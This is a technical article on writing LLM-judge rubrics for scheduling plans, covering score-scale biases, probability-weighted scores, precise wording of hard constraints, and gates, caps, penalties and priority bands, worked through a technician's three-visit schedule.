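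A cut-off such as "send out anything that scores at least 70" depends on agreement, while choosing the best of several similar plans depends on resolution. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Landesberg found that GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

### Changing only the numbers

A cut-off of 70 may also mean something different on another scale, even after conversion. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers on 13 scales. They changed only the minimum and maximum in the prompt, then converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. Across the other 12 scales, 14% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's converted score on the 0–5 scale.

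Ordinary scales were affected too. On open-ended chat questions, the average was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, after conversion to 0–100, and 93.3 on the 0–100 scale. The benchmark most like constrained planning is IFEval, which requires answers to follow explicit instructions. On IFEval, 24% of the 0–100 scores differed from the converted 0–5 scores by more than 10 points, the highest share of the six benchmarks. Some of these differences may arise because GPT-5-mini does not always give the same score when a run is repeated, but that variation probably would not lower an average by 4 points.

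The largest shifts came from scales with awkward limits. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58% of the answers a 7.0, which converts to 80 on a 0–100 scale. On a scale from 6 to 7, it gave 78% of them a 7, which converts to 100. This looks like the same preference for round numbers that makes judges choose multiples of five. Few developers would use a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but a criterion worth 37 points might cause similar trouble if the judge gives 35 as its top mark.

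A score anchor in the prompt, which specified that 7.2 was for a perfect answer, reduced the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 65% to 3% on mathematics problems. On open-ended chat questions, the share fell only from 97% to 72%.

Rankings of whole systems were much more stable. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* also compared eight answer-writing models on six scales and two benchmarks. Their order never changed, although the two most troublesome scales lowered the average score by more than 9 points on one benchmark. After changing scales, a developer can therefore trust a ranking of planners more than a cut-off set on the old scale. Smaller judges may be less dependable in both respects. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the correlation between human judgments and those of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters varied with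 the range of scores.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers then had seven judges score text once with 5 as excellent and once with 1 as excellent. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it to the normal scale, so a judge that followed the descriptions would give the same result both ways. Because judges also vary from run to run, the researchers repeated the normal version to see how often each judge gave the same score again.

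On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 98% of the time when the run was repeated, but only 81% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Gemma's drop was about four times as large, but without the repeated run the two judges would have looked equally sensitive to direction. Agreement was lower after reversal than on repetition in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, though some differences were within the margin of error.

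The study used 1–5 and 1–10 scales, so the size of the effect on a 0–100 scale is unknown. The effect is still a reason for caution with rubrics that count penalty points, where 0 is the best score. Averaging a normal and a reversed score usually matched human judgments or reference labels better than one normal score did. However, in 20 further comparisons, it never clearly beat both the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores. Much of the benefit may come from having a second score.

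### Ways to get a finer score

The effective levels that Gondara and colleagues report apply when the judge gives only its most likely answer. Letting the judge's answers vary and averaging several of them can give more detail. If one plan gets 90, 85, 90, 90 and 85, and another gets 90, 90, 90, 85 and 90, the most common score is 90 for both, but the averages are 88 and 89. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the average of five scores correlated better with human ratings than the most likely score did, whichever model was the judge.

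Averaging costs more as the number of calls rises. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on solutions to research-level mathematics, averages 64 scores per solution in one of its checks. Averaging also helps little if a judge gives nearly everything the same score. In that study, Qwen3-235B's scores on a 1–10 scale were heavily concentrated near 10.

A cheaper method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score before it writes one. The expected score is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its probability:

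expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)

Suppose a judge rates two plans from 1 to 5, and its most likely rating for each is 4, with a probability of 0.6. For the first plan, it assigns 0.3 to a 5 and 0.1 to a 3, so the expected score is 4.2. For the second, these two probabilities are swapped, and the expected score is 3.8. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the expected scores are 80 and 70, whereas the most likely ratings would tie. G-Eval used expected scores in 2023 to deal with its many ties.

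*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that the expected score, the probability-weighted average of a judge's possible scores, was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time on a 9-point scale, using the expected score raised its accuracy at identifying the better of two responses from 84% to 88%. Lengthening the scale to 99 points did not have the same effect, and GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17% on the 9-point scale.

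Using expected scores partly conflicts with the advice to ask for evidence before the score. Once a judge has written its reasons, it tends to put nearly all the probability on one number, which leaves less detail to recover. With expected scores, explaining first lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a capable judge, the evidence is probably worth the small loss in accuracy, especially for plans that require arithmetic.

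The developer also needs access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens (the pieces of text a model writes), which may leave out some scores on a 0–100 scale. Some models also write 85 as two tokens, which complicates the sum.

A yes/no question avoids both difficulties. *Auditing the Judge* divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which gives a score anywhere between 0 and 1. This score can rank items that would tie on a plain verdict. But it represents the judge's confidence, not the degree of merit, so a 0.9 for "lunch lasts at least 30 minutes" does not mean that the technician gets 27 minutes.

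The judges in these experiments on scales and scoring methods mostly assessed general text, such as chat responses, summaries and solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the test sets include a few planning tasks, but none of the experiments focused on constrained plans, and none used the strongest models of late 2026. The ties that Claude Opus 4.6 produced on travel itineraries suggest that judges also use few distinct scores when they grade plans. A developer can test this for a given judge by having it score a few hundred plans and calculating the effective number of levels.

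The remaining option is to have code calculate the 0–100 score from many yes/no criteria. Each point then has a known source, but the score is not necessarily finer. Ten equally weighted criteria allow 11 totals, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. If plans meet each criterion half the time, independently of the others, the score has 5.7 effective levels. If they meet each one 90% of the time, it has 3.2, fewer than any of the 1–5 ratings in the format study. Unequal weights create more possible totals, but a criterion that nearly every plan meets still separates very few plans. A rubric for choosing between good plans needs criteria that good plans often fail, such as ten spare minutes after every drive, which P1 does not have.

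## How should rules on schema, feasibility and time order be written?

A hard constraint needs more careful wording than a preference, because one wrong verdict can reject a valid plan or pass an invalid one. The judge's prompt also has to include the rule, or the judge might not enforce it.

### A rule missing from the prompt

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, describe a case in which a judge's prompt left out such a rule. They were training a small model to write software tools, each consisting of a Python function and a JSON description that gives the function's name. If the code has no function by that name, no model can call the tool, and a validator gave such tools a reward of zero. The judge, Qwen3-30B, was prompted to look for qualities such as descriptive names and code divided into sensible functions.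 It gave high marks for clarity to tools with many functions, whether or not the named function was among them. A missing function only halved the judge's part of the reward.

The share of tools with a missing function fell from 23% to zero over the first five training steps, then rose to about 14% in the next two. Tam and colleagues blame the rise on the mismatch between the validator and the judge. That explanation is incomplete, because they also report that tools with this fault never reached the judge, so it could not have rewarded the fault directly. The judge may instead have encouraged a style of code that led to the fault.

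They then rewrote the prompt so that the judge had to look for the named function before any other analysis, and give an overall score of zero if it was missing. They also added scored examples of bad tools. They report no results from after the change, so it is unclear how much the new wording helped. Still, it takes little effort to follow their advice and put every rule that the validator enforces into the judge's prompt, with an example that breaks it. For the technician, P2 and P3 could serve as those examples.

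Judges can also misread a rule that is in the prompt. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), one rule required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent edited a file it had just created, and the judge passed the edit, reasoning that the agent already knew the contents. The study counts this as a mistake. A rule that explicitly covered new files would have made this mistake less likely.

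### Vague and precise wordings

This table gives a vague and a precise version of each rule for the technician. The rows on capacity, budget and places assume three extra facts: the van carries two spare pumps, parking can cost at most €20 a day, and the dispatcher supplies a list of lunch venues.

| Rule | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Return valid JSON. | The output is one JSON array, with or without a code fence, and no other text. |
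| Fields and types | Include all the details. | Every entry has `site`, `start` and `end`, and all three are strings. Ignore extra fields. |
| Permitted values | Use sensible values. | `site` is A, B, C or lunch. Times have the form HH:MM, from 00:00 to 23:59. |
| Completeness | Cover the visits. | A, B and C appear exactly once each, and lunch at most once. |
| Duration | Allow enough time at each site. | A and C last at least 60 minutes, and B at least 90. |
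| Travel | Leave realistic travel time. | At least 30 minutes separate the end of one visit and the start of the next, not counting lunch. |
| Site hours | Respect the sites' hours. | A starts between 09:00 and 11:00 inclusive. C ends at 15:00 or earlier. |
| Capacity | Don't overload the van. | The day's visits use no more than two spare pumps. |
| Budget | Keep parking costs reasonable. | The listed parking charges for the day add up to €20 or less. |
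| Places | Use real places. | Any lunch venue in the plan is on the supplied list. |
| Precedence | Use a logical order. | A starts before B starts. |
| Overlap | Avoid clashes. | No entry starts before the previous one ends. |
| Listing | Keep it chronological. | No entry starts earlier than the entry listed above it. |
| Clock | Use clear times. | All times are local and on the same date. Every entry ends later than it starts. |

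### Format and completeness

Most disputes about format concern output that is only slightly wrong. Models often wrap JSON in a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code. *SaaSBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, removes fences from the judge's replies before parsing them, but not from the work being graded. Whether a fence is a fault in a plan depends on who or what will use the plan next. It won't bother a human dispatcher, but it could stop dispatch software from importing the plan. The same test applies to extra fields. If they cause no trouble, the judge can ignore them and any claims they contain.

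The format also needs a way to report that no valid plan exists. Suppose the customer at B needed the technician to leave by 11:30. The visit to A cannot end before 10:00, and the drive and the visit to B take another two hours, so no schedule would work. A rubric that requires three visits would fail a planner for reporting this correctly. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 planning problems written in Bangla, includes 256 impossible problems and specifies a fixed JSON response for them. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn travel planning, first checks whether the response should be a plan, a question or a report that no plan is possible. It assesses the itinerary only if a plan was the right response.

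Completeness needs its own rule because leaving work out makes the other rules easier to satisfy. For example, a plan that contained only the visit to A could not break the rules on trips or order.

### Travel, opening hours, money and places

A precise rule can still be wrong. "Leave 30 minutes between entries" is easy to test, but it would fail P1, where lunch starts as soon as the visit to B ends. The rule in the table avoids this by measuring the time between visits and leaving lunch out. Testing every rule on a plan known to be valid will catch such mistakes.

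*WorldTravel* (2026), a benchmark of 150 trips in five European cities, expresses its feasibility rules as formulas. For any two consecutive activities:

next start ≥ previous end + travel time + arrival buffer

The buffer allows for delays such as queues and security checks, and adding one can change the verdict on a plan. If the technician arrived at B at 10:30 and needed five minutes to park, P1 would be invalid because the job could not start until 10:35. The developer therefore has to specify whether the 30 minutes are door to door.

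Opening hours cause a similar ambiguity. *WorldTravel* requires the whole visit to fall within a venue's hours, whereas the technician's rule for A restricts only the start. "Visit A between 09:00 and 11:00" could mean either. Under the stricter reading, P3 would break a second rule, because its visit to A lasts from 11:00 to 12:00. The word "inclusive" also matters because P3 starts that visit at exactly 11:00. Such borderline cases are common in BanglaPlan, where Masud and colleagues made many problems impossible by a small margin, such as a need for 187 units when only 186 are available.

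For budgets, the judge should have the sum of the supplied prices and not rely on the total stated in the plan. On one BanglaPlan problem, GPT-6.1 Sol exceeded a budget of 61,799 taka by one taka but reported a total of 60,300. The source of the limit also matters, because in *Trip+* a budget is a hard constraint only if the traveller states a limit in the conversation, even if their profile includes a usual budget range.

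If a rule says only that places must be "real", the judge may rely on its memory. *Trip+* instead checks places, opening hours and prices against a fixed set of records for 40 Chinese cities. A café too new to be in the records would fail, but it would fail consistently, and the planner had access to the same records.

### Order, clocks and dates

Correct order and chronological listing are different requirements. P3 lists its entries chronologically but schedules B before A. Another plan might have valid times but list the visit to C first. If dispatch software sorts the entries, the developer can drop the listing rule. In either case, the checker should sort the entries by start time before checking travel, or one misplaced entry could look like several impossible trips.

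The technician's times all fall on one day in one place, so hours and minutes are enough. But on a night shift, a visit from 23:30 to 00:30 would appear to end 23 hours before it began, and a 50-minute flight into a time zone one hour behind would appear to land ten minutes before take-off. Timestamps with a date and an offset from UTC solve both problems. Masud and colleagues require them in every answer, using Bangladesh's offset of +06:00.

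They also settle whether the start date is day 0 and whether a day means a period of 24 hours. If a part ordered at 15:00 on Monday takes three days to arrive, it might be due at 15:00 on Thursday or at any time that day. A visit at noon on Thursday would be valid only under the second reading.

### Counting a fault once

One mistake can break several rules. If the format had entries for drives, P2's drive from 10:00 to 10:30 would overlap the visit to B at 10:15, so the missing 15 minutes would count as both a travel fault and an overlap.

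Published rubrics can have the same problem. The rubric in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which grades plans for groups of people, gives 25% of the weight to credible information, including whether travel times fit the distances. It gives another 20% to a feasible timeline, including whether the plan allows for travel. A plan that allows far too little time for a drive could lose points under both.

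The solution is to make the rules mutually exclusive. For the technician, the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next can decide which rule applies:

- If it is negative, the visits overlap, and the travel rule does not apply.
- If it is zero or more but leaves less than 30 minutes after lunch is subtracted, the fault is travel.

P2 leaves 15 minutes between A and B, so its fault is too little travel time. If the visit to B started at 09:45, the only fault would be an overlap.

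The precedence rule compares start times for the same reason. Under the more natural wording, "B starts after A ends", a 09:45 start at B would break both the precedence rule and the overlap rule. Under the version in the table, it breaks only the overlap rule, while P3 breaks only the precedence rule. Two separate mistakes should still count as two, as when a plan puts B before A and also leaves only 15 minutes for the drive.

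*WorldTravel* avoids double counting differently, by testing overlap, travel and the arrival buffer with a single formula. A failure counts as one fault, but the verdict alone doesn't show whether the technician needs five more minutes to park or has been booked for two jobs at the same time.

### The order of checks and the severity of faults

Some checks depend on others. A grader cannot check travel times in a plan that does not parse, or the position of a site that is missing. A sensible sequence is to check parsing first, then fields and values, then completeness, then the times of individual entries, and finally overlap, travel and precedence.

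When a check fails, later checks that depend on it should get a third verdict, "not checked". Marking them as failed would count one stray comma as a dozen faults, and marking them as passed would credit the plan for travel times that nobody has checked. Checks that don't depend on the fault can still run. For example, if the visit to C has "2pm" as its end time, the plan breaks the format rule, but the checker can still find the missing 15 minutes between A and B.

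Reporting format results separately also shows what to improve in a planner. On BanglaPlan, Gemma 3 12B answered only 8.5% of the problems correctly, but 70.3% of its outputs broke the required format. It got 28.6% of the others right. That is still a poor result, but fixing the format would be the easiest improvement.

A plan that does not parse should still count in the planner's overall results. *SaaSBench* leaves an item out of the score if the judge's reply does not parse, which is reasonable because the judge made the error. Leaving out unparseable plans would let a planner raise its average by returning broken JSON on the hardest days.

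The checks are not ordered by severity. A stray comma stops everything, yet the planner can correct it in seconds. The precedence check comes last, but if the technician has to shut off the gas at A before starting work at B, P3 is dangerous, whereas P2 is only late. A judge given a numbered list of rules might treat rule 1 as the most important, so the developer can label the list as an order of checking and mark each rule's severity separately. The developer then chooses between gates, caps and penalties to set how much a fault should count against the plan.

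### The line between hard and soft

Benchmarks differ in how they separate hard constraints from soft ones. *Trip+* classifies requirements by their source. Facts about the world, such as closing times and travel times, determine whether a plan is feasible and are hard constraints. The traveller's explicit requests, such as dates, required hotels and spending limits, are also hard. Anything inferred from the traveller's profile is soft. For example, train travel is a soft constraint if the profile merely favours trains, but becomes a hard one if the traveller says "we must go by train".

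*FLEX-TRAVELPLANNER* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) uses the wording of the request to distinguish hard requirements from soft ones, and tests what happens when they conflict. In 134 scenarios, a traveller with a fixed budget added a wish, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant at least twice "if possible". The researchers set each budget too low to cover both this wish and the traveller's other requirements, so the right response was to give up the wish. GPT-4o went over budget in 59% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 62%. Both models are old, and they were writing plans rather than judging them. But a rubric that listed "stays within budget" and "two Indian dinners" as separate criteria could lead a judge to make the same mistake. A better wording is "Award points for Indian dinners only if the total cost is within budget."

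Masud and colleagues add a strict order among the preferences. A BanglaPlan problem has hard constraints, then ranked objectives, then a tie-break. For example, a planner might have to find the earliest finish, choose the earliest first start among the plans that share it, and settle any remaining tie by task number. Each objective matters only when plans tie on all the earlier ones. If the technician ranked lunch above an early finish, P1 would beat any plan without lunch, however early that plan finished. This removes the need for weights but rules out compromise. A technician who would skip lunch to get home two hours earlier would still need weights.

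A strict order gives every solvable problem one right answer, which code can match exactly, but a plan can then be marked wrong without breaking any hard constraint. Of 50 wrong plans checked from the small model Qwen3.5-2B, 49 broke a hard constraint. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's six wrong plans for the solvable problems, two broke a hard constraint, one was valid but worse than the best plan, and three missed only a tie-break. A rubric for constrained plans should separate these three kinds of error, especially if the planner is strong. Otherwise the dispatcher might reject a good schedule because two equally good visits were in the wrong order.

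### Requirements that resist the division

Some requirements are hard in one setting and soft in another. *WorldTravel* treats the choice of hotel as soft even when the traveller has named the hotel, whereas *Trip+* treats a required hotel as hard. One test in *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) uses hospital rosters in which even the number of nurses on a shift is soft. A roster loses 100 points for each missing nurse and 1 to 3 points for refusing a nurse's request. Treating staffing as soft makes sense if a roster that is one nurse short is better than none, but not if the law sets a minimum.

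A sharp limit can also misrepresent what people want. The customer at C might not mind if the technician finished at 15:05 but would be annoyed if it were 16:00. The rubric can then have both a hard limit, such as 15:30, and a preference for finishing by 15:00. *Trip+* gives partial credit for pace. For a traveller who likes relaxed days, a plan gets full marks on that check if its busiest day has up to three attractions, half marks if it has four, and none if it has five or more.

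Other requirements are hard even though the customer never mentions them. *ATLAS* (2025), a travel-planning system, distinguishes explicit from implicit constraints, and one of its example constraints is a different restaurant for every meal. Many travellers would agree with that, but someone who wants to return to a favourite café would not. A developer who wants an implicit rule enforced should put it in the rubric, where the customer or dispatcher can object to it.

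People may also change their minds about what is essential as they plan. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents. One traveller started with a loose idea of watching the sunset from a park, then tied it to the time of sunset, and ended up having to plan everything else that day around it. Another deliberately left restaurants undecided after facing long waits on an earlier trip. A rule that every meal must have a named restaurant would fail that traveller's plan even though it matched what the traveller wanted.

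### Vague requests read as hard rules

One traveller in the same interviews mentioned a general interest in museums and received an itinerary with four museum visits in three days. Those sessions used planning tools from 2024, but newer models still sometimes treat preferences as hard constraints. Goel and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash translate travel requests into formal optimization problems. The model treated 17 of 124 preferences as hard constraints (14%) and 5 of 116 hard constraints as preferences (4%).

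Of the 17 overly strict readings, 11 did no harm, and none of the 5 mistakes in the other direction made a plan fail. A judge that treats a preference as a hard constraint might do more harm than a planner that does so. The planner can often satisfy the preference without making its plan worse, but the judge will reject every valid plan that doesn't satisfy it.

Judges can also apply vague words too strictly. *Trip+* uses language models to rate how comfortable an itinerary would be. A human check of the ratings found an activity at 09:02 that had received 2 out of 5 for schedule comfort because it was an "early start". Defining an early start in the rubric, for example as "before 08:00", would have prevented this.

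Goel and colleagues sort requirements by their wording. "Must", "cannot" and "avoid" mark hard constraints, "should" and "plan to" mark strong preferences, and "prefer", "would like" and "ideally" mark weak ones. This list is a useful start, but it doesn't account for tone. In the note about the baby's nap from the customer at B, "avoid" would signal a hard constraint, although "please" and "usually" suggest a polite request. Nobody could test that constraint without knowing when the nap is.

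The dispatcher should ask the customer before anyone writes the rule. If the baby sleeps from about 12:30 to 14:00 and the customer would only mildly mind a visit then, the rubric can include "Preference: the visit to B does not overlap with 12:30–14:00." The label marks the request as soft, and the judge can check the plan against the times. P1 satisfies the preference because its visit to B ends at noon.

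## How should a broken hard constraint change the score?

Once the checks show which hard constraints a plan breaks, the developer needs a rule for combining those verdicts with the plan's quality in one score. A poorly designed rule will reward P2 for finishing first, even though P2 is invalid.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an early finish is the only preference. A plan's *raw quality*, Q, is 100 minus one point for every minute it runs past 13:45, with a minimum of 0. P2 finishes at 13:45, so its raw quality is 100. P1 and P3 finish at 14:00, so theirs is 85.

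### Four rules

An additive penalty takes off a fixed number of points for each broken hard constraint. If k is the number of broken constraints and each one costs 10 points:

score = Q − 10k

A *cap* is a maximum score for any plan that breaks a given hard constraint. With a cap of 40:

score = Q if k = 0; the smaller of Q and 40 if k > 0

A *gate* denies an invalid plan any credit for quality:

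score = Q if k = 0; 0 if k > 0

*Priority bands* reserve a range of scores for each kind of fault. In this example, plans that break the schema get 0–19, infeasible plans 20–39, plans in the wrong order 40–59 and valid plans 60–100. A plan with several faults goes into the lowest band that applies, and its raw quality sets its place there. For a band that runs from L to U:

score = L + (U − L) × Q / 100

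P1 therefore gets 60 + 40 × 0.85 = 94, P2 gets 20 + 19 × 1 = 39, and P3 gets 40 + 19 × 0.85 ≈ 56.

| Rule | P1 (valid) | P2 (too little travel time) | P3 (wrong order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw quality only | 85 | 100 | 85 |
| Penalty of 10 | 85 | 90 | 75 |
| Cap of 40 | 85 | 40 | 40 |
| Gate | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority bands | 94 | 39 | 56 |

With the 10-point penalty, the invalid plan P2 scores highest. A dispatcher who sends out every plan scoring at least 70 would send out all three. Under the cap, the gate or the bands, the dispatcher would send out only P1.

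P3 falls in a higher band than P2 because this developer ranked a wrong order as less serious than a lack of driving time. If a wrong order would be dangerous, those two bands should swap places.

P2 also scores at the top of its band because breaking a rule let it finish early. The size of the fault may be a better guide for scoring invalid plans than raw quality. P2 allows half of the 30 minutes it needs, so it would score about 30, halfway up the band. A plan that allowed 28 minutes would score about 38.

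Bands also bring the scores of valid plans closer together. Each extra minute now lowers P1's score by only 0.4 points, so rounding to whole numbers would make some valid plans tie. Keeping the decimals avoids this.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty of more than 15 points would put P2 below P1. But a valid plan that ended at 15:00 would have a raw quality of only 25, and keeping P2 below that plan would take a penalty of more than 75. No invalid plan can outscore a valid one if, for each broken constraint:

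penalty > highest raw quality of any invalid plan − lowest raw quality of any valid plan

If valid and invalid plans can both have any raw quality from 0 to 100, the penalty has to be more than 100 to keep every invalid plan below every valid one. With a penalty of 101, P2 would drop from 100 to −1. A developer who wants to stay on a 0–100 scale would then raise all negative scores to 0, which gives every invalid plan a 0, just as a gate does.

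Similarly, a cap is safe only if every valid plan scores above it. Under the cap of 40, P2 still beats the valid plan that ends at 15:00, by 40 to 25. The bands prevent this by starting valid plans at 60. Even with a gate, an invalid plan can tie with a very poor valid one at 0, unless valid plans start at 1.

Smaller penalties make sense for requirements that people would trade against each other. Under ASTOR's penalties for hospital rosters, 34 refused requests can outweigh a missing nurse, which is acceptable where staffing is a soft constraint. No number of granted requests should make up for breaking a hard constraint.

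Additive penalties are also too small when a plan doesn't parse. The checker finds one fault and marks the rules on travel and order "not checked", but a language model can often still read the plan and judge its quality. At 10 points per fault, a plan that no software can import would then lose fewer points than a plan that parses but has two faults. A plan that doesn't parse therefore needs to fail a separate gate or go in the bottom band, even if the developer uses penalties for everything else.

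### Rules in published evaluations

TripScore, the travel-planning benchmark, uses a gate with two levels of failure. Qu and colleagues calculate the reward for a plan as:

reward = format + common sense + w₃ × general quality + w₄ × preferences

A plan that fails the format checks gets −3 for format and 0 for common sense, which covers opening hours, chronological order and other feasibility checks. A plan that passes the format checks but fails on common sense gets 1 − 1 = 0. A valid plan gets 1 + 1 = 2 before the formula adds any points for quality, so even the worst valid plan scores 2 points more than the best invalid one.

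General quality and preferences are each a weighted average between 0 and 1. General quality has a weight of 1, and preferences have a weight of 0.1 for requests with options from a fixed list and 1.4 for requests in the user's own words. Valid plans therefore score between 2 and 3.1 on the first kind of request and between 2 and 4.4 on the second.

The large gap between the scores of valid and invalid plans makes averages hard to interpret. On requests with listed options, GPT-5.4 had an average reward of 1.69, which is lower than any valid plan can score. But about three-quarters of its plans were valid, and the pass rates imply that those averaged about 2.9. Most of the difference between the two averages comes from the 18% of plans that failed on format, which scored −3 each. Reporting the share of valid plans separately from their average quality avoids this confusion.

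A broken hard constraint can also cap the score. *HYVE* (Tan, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps language models work with logs and other machine data. GPT-4.1 grades some of the system's structured answers from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. An answer that doesn't parse gets 1, and one that parses but breaks the required schema gets at most 2, which converts to 25 on a 0–100 scale.

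The anchor for a 2 covers both answers with the right content in the wrong structure and answers with a valid structure but major errors, so the two kinds can tie. That is reasonable if software will read the answer, since it might not be able to use either, but it is harsh on the first kind if a person will read it.

*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) treats the same fault in very different ways. It evaluates plans for answering business questions, such as how escalation rates differed by time zone. Each plan lists its steps, with the tool each step uses and the earlier steps it depends on. Before scoring, code rejects any plan whose steps depend on each other in a circle.

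A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then compares the plan's steps with those of a reference plan and gives one of seven ratings. A plan that is not valid JSON gets the lowest, "Extremely Bad", however well its steps match. Nathan and colleagues also calculate a score from 0 to 100, with 20 points for format and 80 shared among six other criteria. A plan whose only flaw is a stray comma could therefore be rated "Extremely Bad" and still score 80, when the best planner in the study averaged 84.8.

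### Zero or partial credit?

The argument for a strict gate is that nobody can use an invalid plan. The technician cannot drive from A to B in 15 minutes, so a score that counts P2's early finish gives credit for something that will never happen. A gate is also easy to explain, and it prevents a planner from making up for an impossible drive by improving the lunch break.

But a gate gives the same score to very different failures. A plan that allows 28 minutes for a 30-minute drive gets 0, and so does one that schedules all three visits for 09:00. Some invalid plans are also easy to repair. If everything in P2 after the visit to A moved back by 15 minutes, the plan would be valid and finish at 14:00, like P1. If a person or a program will repair plans before anyone acts on them, P2 deserves a score above 0.

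A pass/fail score is least informative when nearly every plan fails. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems in plain English, including factory jobs, nurse rosters and university timetables. The newest model was GPT-5.5, from April 2026. On average, the models produced a valid schedule only 15% of the time, and on some of the harder sets most models never produced one.

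Sharma and Sharma therefore also counted broken constraints. On 470 of the problems, in their plainest wording, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced valid schedules 10.2% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 9.6% of the time. A gate would score the two about the same. But Gemini's schedules were typically much closer to being valid, with a median of 0.14 broken hard constraints per assignment (such as one nurse on one shift), compared with 0.32 for Haiku.

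Partial credit can also guide a search for a valid plan. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a set of travel plans, then repeatedly combine and revise the better ones. The existing checker only passed or failed each plan. They changed it to describe each fault in words and add up penalties for all the broken constraints, so that a perfect plan scored 0 and every other plan scored below 0.

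The model solved only 5.6% of the problems in one attempt. On most problems, a pass/fail score would therefore have failed all the early plans, and the search could not have chosen among them. With the graded score and the descriptions, the search solved 95.6% of the problems, compared with 55.6% for writing up to 800 independent plans and keeping any that passed.

These results don't show how much the graded score contributed by itself. In one comparison, adding descriptions of the faults to the prompt raised the success rate from 76% to 91%, so these descriptions accounted for much of the benefit. Lee and colleagues used partial credit only during the search, and counted a problem as solved only if the final plan met every constraint.

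Training raises the same issue. Qu and colleagues trained planners with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes eight plans for each request. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Plans with above-average rewards become more likely, and those below average become less likely. If a strict gate gives all eight plans 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that request.

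TripScore's two levels of failure help in such cases. Suppose six of the eight plans fail on format and the other two fail only on common sense. The average reward is −2.25, and the two readable plans score 2.25 points above it, so the model learns to write more plans like them even before it has produced a valid one.

However, a severe penalty can leave the model learning little about what makes one valid plan better than another. Suppose seven plans are valid, with rewards between 2.6 and 3.0, and the eighth gets −3 for a format error. The standard deviation is then about 1.9, and dividing by it leaves the best and worst valid plans only about 0.2 apart. The model mostly learns to avoid the format error.

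After this training, the small model Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the format checks rose from 77% to 88% for requests in users' own words, but only from 74% to 76% for requests with listed options. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the experiment did not compare TripScore's levels with a gate that gives every failure 0. The model already passed most of the format checks before this stage, so groups with eight format failures were probably rare. Partial credit should matter more for a planner that rarely succeeds.

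How a broken hard constraint should change the score depends on what the score is for. A dispatcher about to send out a plan needs a gate that rejects any plan with a broken hard constraint. A developer improving a planner needs to know how far each plan was from being valid, and can calculate both scores from the same verdicts.

### Measures that reward doing less

Partial credit can reward a planner for leaving work out, as SCHEDBench's two graded measures show:

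violation rate = broken hard constraints / assignments in the schedule

coverage = assignments in the schedule / assignments required

If each visit is an assignment, P2 has one broken constraint in three visits, so its violation rate is 0.33 and its coverage is 100%. A plan that leaves out B and visits A and C on time has a violation rate of 0 and coverage of 67%. Skipping a customer thus scores better than arriving 15 minutes late if violation rate is the only measure. Coverage alone doesn't account for broken constraints, so a plan that put all three visits at 09:00 would get 100%. Sharma and Sharma therefore interpret the violation rate only alongside coverage.

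A planner could also lower its violation rate by adding harmless entries. If lunch counted as an assignment, P2's rate would fall from 0.33 to 0.25 with no change to the driving. Dividing by the number of assignments required, rather than the number in the schedule, prevents this.

If the developer wants a single number, a missing visit has to lower the score by more than the faults the planner avoids by leaving it out. Dropping B from P2 avoids one fault, so the omission should count as more than one. Lee and colleagues score a similar task, in which the planner has to fit in as many meetings as possible, by taking off points both for people the plan fails to meet and for meetings that clash with someone's schedule.

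Average quality can mislead in the same way if it covers only the valid plans. On the full SCHEDBench set, GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 56% of the problems, and its median valid schedule was 10.5% worse than the best known solution. Qwen3.5-122B's median valid schedule was only 7.5% worse, but just 14% of its schedules were valid. It may have looked better because its few successes were on easier problems. It would be fairer to compare the two models on the problems that both solved, or to give every failure a score of 0.

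### Why code should apply the rule

The judge should return a verdict on each constraint that it checks and a score for quality, and code should do the rest. This code applies the bands from the example:

```
if schema_faults:
    low, high = 0, 19
elif feasibility_faults:
    low, high = 20, 39
elif order_faults:
    low, high = 40, 59
else:
    low, high = 60, 100

score = low + (high - low) * raw_quality / 100
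```

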